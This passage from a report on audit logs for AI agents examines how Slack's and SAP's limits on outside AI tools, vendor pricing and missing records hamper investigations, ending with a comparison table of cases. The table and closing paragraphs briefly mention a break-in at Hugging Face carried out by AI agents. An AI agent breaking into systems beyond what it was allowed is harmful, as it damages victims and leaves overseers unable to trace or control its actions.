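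A provider could restore much of the lost evidence without storing anyone's messages. It could send a signed receipt with each reply, containing the time and a hash of the prompt and reply. The bank would have to keep the receipt with its own copy of the text, which nobody can recover from the hash, and anyone could later check that the two matched. If the provider numbered each customer's receipts, a gap in the numbers would show that the bank had lost or discarded one.

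Providers don't always accept having no record. Anthropic presumably has its 30-day rule for some models so that it can investigate misuse.

### Slack, SAP and outside AI tools

Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, and SAP, whose software many companies use to manage orders and accounts, both limit what other companies' AI tools can do with customers' data. These limits concern business data more than audit logs, but they still affect an agent's decision log because it has to include what the agent read.

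Other programs request data from Slack through an interface called an API. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) announced new terms on 29 May 2025, which applied immediately to new apps and a month later to existing ones. The terms prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes of the data, and its use in large language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). *Slack API Terms Update Restricts Data Exports and LLM Usage* (Allen, 2025) describes the last restriction more narrowly, as a ban on training. Slack also set new limits on how fast apps from outside its marketplace can fetch messages, but customers' existing in-house apps kept the old limits.

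Slack (2025) said it wanted to protect customer data and strengthen security. But McLaughlin and Palazzolo's *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* reports that the restriction applies even where customers have given permission. That weakens the privacy argument, although the employees who wrote the messages may not have agreed to share them. Glean, one of the companies affected, could no longer store Slack data long-term, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Salesforce sells its own AI agents, and Allen sees the change as a move towards "proprietary AI control" as well as better security.

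By October 2025, Slack was offering narrower access, including a Real-Time Search API in limited release (Slack, 2025). If an outside agent can search messages but not store them, its maker can't keep the text that led to an action. After a complaint, the customer could check the original text only if Slack still had the message and nobody had edited it. Slack could avoid this by letting customers log the messages an agent used, while still prohibiting bulk copies.

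SAP's policy of 27 April 2026 goes further by restricting outside agents' use of its APIs to plan, select or carry out actions, except through routes SAP endorses, according to Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026). It also restricts large-scale extraction and workarounds through proxies or gateways. Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, defended the policy as necessary governance for a system that many customers share. In an interview for Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't*, he indicated that outside agents must go through Joule, SAP's own assistant, using A2A.

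In a presentation, SAP (2026) justified the policy by saying that AI agents were overwhelming its interfaces with requests and that attackers were targeting AI tools. A VentureBeat article sponsored by SAP adds an argument close to trade secrecy. It argues that an agent that follows a sales order through delivery, billing and the accounts learns how SAP has defined and connected those things over five decades, as well as the customer's own data.

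These reasons support some control but don't clearly require a rule against outside agents. SAP could cap how many requests any agent makes, regardless of who built it, and approve outside tools that pass a security review. The trade secret argument is plausible for an agent that maps the whole system but much weaker for one that changes a single order.

Critics think SAP wants to control which AI its customers use. Neither SAP nor Slack gives competition as a reason, so this is an inference from the fact that both sell AI tools that benefit from the restrictions. A fair test would be to check whether a vendor's own agents face the same limits. Techzine points out that Salesforce and ServiceNow, another maker of business software, don't block outside agents in this way, which suggests that such a ban isn't technically necessary.

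Sending every outside agent through one entry point could improve audit logs or weaken them. SAP could identify each agent in its log, but it would also hold the record of how Joule turned a request into an action, and the outside agent would receive only what A2A passes back. A customer that logs its agents' calls through its own gateway should ask SAP whether the gateway counts as a workaround.

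Salesforce showed another way into SAP at a recent conference, where an agent entered suppliers into the system, according to Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026). Salesforce argues that this broke no rule because the agent used the ordinary screens, through service accounts, and didn't call the protected interfaces. Experts disagreed about whether it violated the spirit of the policy. This route is probably the worst for an investigator, since SAP's log may record only a shared login, as the bank's log recorded only "loan-ops".

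SAP has tried to reassure customers. One of its experts said the policy was "not about shutting doors" (ASUG, *SAP API Policy Overview*, 2026). In October, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, described an open strategy with "full interoperability" through SAP's agent gateway (Tredger, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI*, 2026). The gateway would let outside agents in, but SAP controls it, which is what the critics object to.

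### Cost and revenue

Among these cases, SAP most clearly gives the load on its systems as a reason. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, says SAP has to slow an interface down when "millions of calls" arrive, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. MCP's maintainers had a related worry, that requirements for businesses would burden everyone else.

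Judging by Microsoft's prices, storing basic entries costs little, so the objection is stronger against constant requests than against keeping a log. A vendor could send each customer one file a night, and the bank then wouldn't need to query the vendor's live system. If the bank's agent left 10 million records a month, each file would contain about 330,000.

No vendor in these cases says it withholds logs to make money. That motive is inferred from the fact that Microsoft and Salesforce have charged for detailed logs. Microsoft later included many of them in its standard tier, so it could evidently afford to do so. At SAP, Klein says customers don't have to pay for access to their own data, while Forrester warns of a "pricing cliff" in 2027. Providing basic records for free and charging for analysis would address most of the concern about charging for logs.

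### The cases side by side

| Case | Kind of gap | Vendor's explanation | What outsiders infer or allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot: file names | Incomplete | Fault, since repaired | – |
| Copilot Studio: settings changes | Missing | Fault, since repaired; later gaps not reproduced | The repair did not last |
| Claude Cowork before August 2026 | Missing from central records | None for the release without a log | Unfinished product |
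| Hidden reasoning | Out of reach | Trade secrets, safety | – |
| Microsoft mailbox logs, 2023 | Missing for customers without the licence | Customers have different needs | Revenue |
| Salesforce event logs, Drift breach | Out of reach without the add-on | None found | Revenue |
| MCP and A2A | Unjoined | Simplicity for MCP; security and trade secrets for A2A | – |
| PocketOS | Out of reach | None found | – |
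| Attack on Hugging Face | Out of reach and unjoined | Trade secrets, for cuts to METR's report | Legal exposure |
| Zero data retention | Missing at the provider | The customer asked for it | – |
| ChatGPT logs | Out of reach until a court ordered access | Privacy, security of users' data | Legal exposure |
| Slack | Out of reach for outside tools | Customer data, security | Competition |
| SAP | Out of reach for outside agents | Traffic, security, its business definitions | Competition, revenue |

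A vendor's reasons for withholding a record matter most when the record exists but the customer can't get it, because the vendor or a court can still release it, as happened with the ChatGPT conversations. When no record exists, as with the Commerce Department's earlier mailbox logs, customers have to challenge the vendor's reasons before an incident occurs.

The parties requesting logs also differ in their connection to them. The publishers wanted strangers' conversations, while the Commerce Department wanted records of its own mailboxes. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in by agents whose transcripts contained both evidence of the break-in and OpenAI's secrets. A privacy or trade secret argument that succeeds against one of these parties may fail against another.

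Nor does every empty cell mean that a vendor refused. It isn't known, for example, whether PocketOS asked Cursor or Anthropic for their records.
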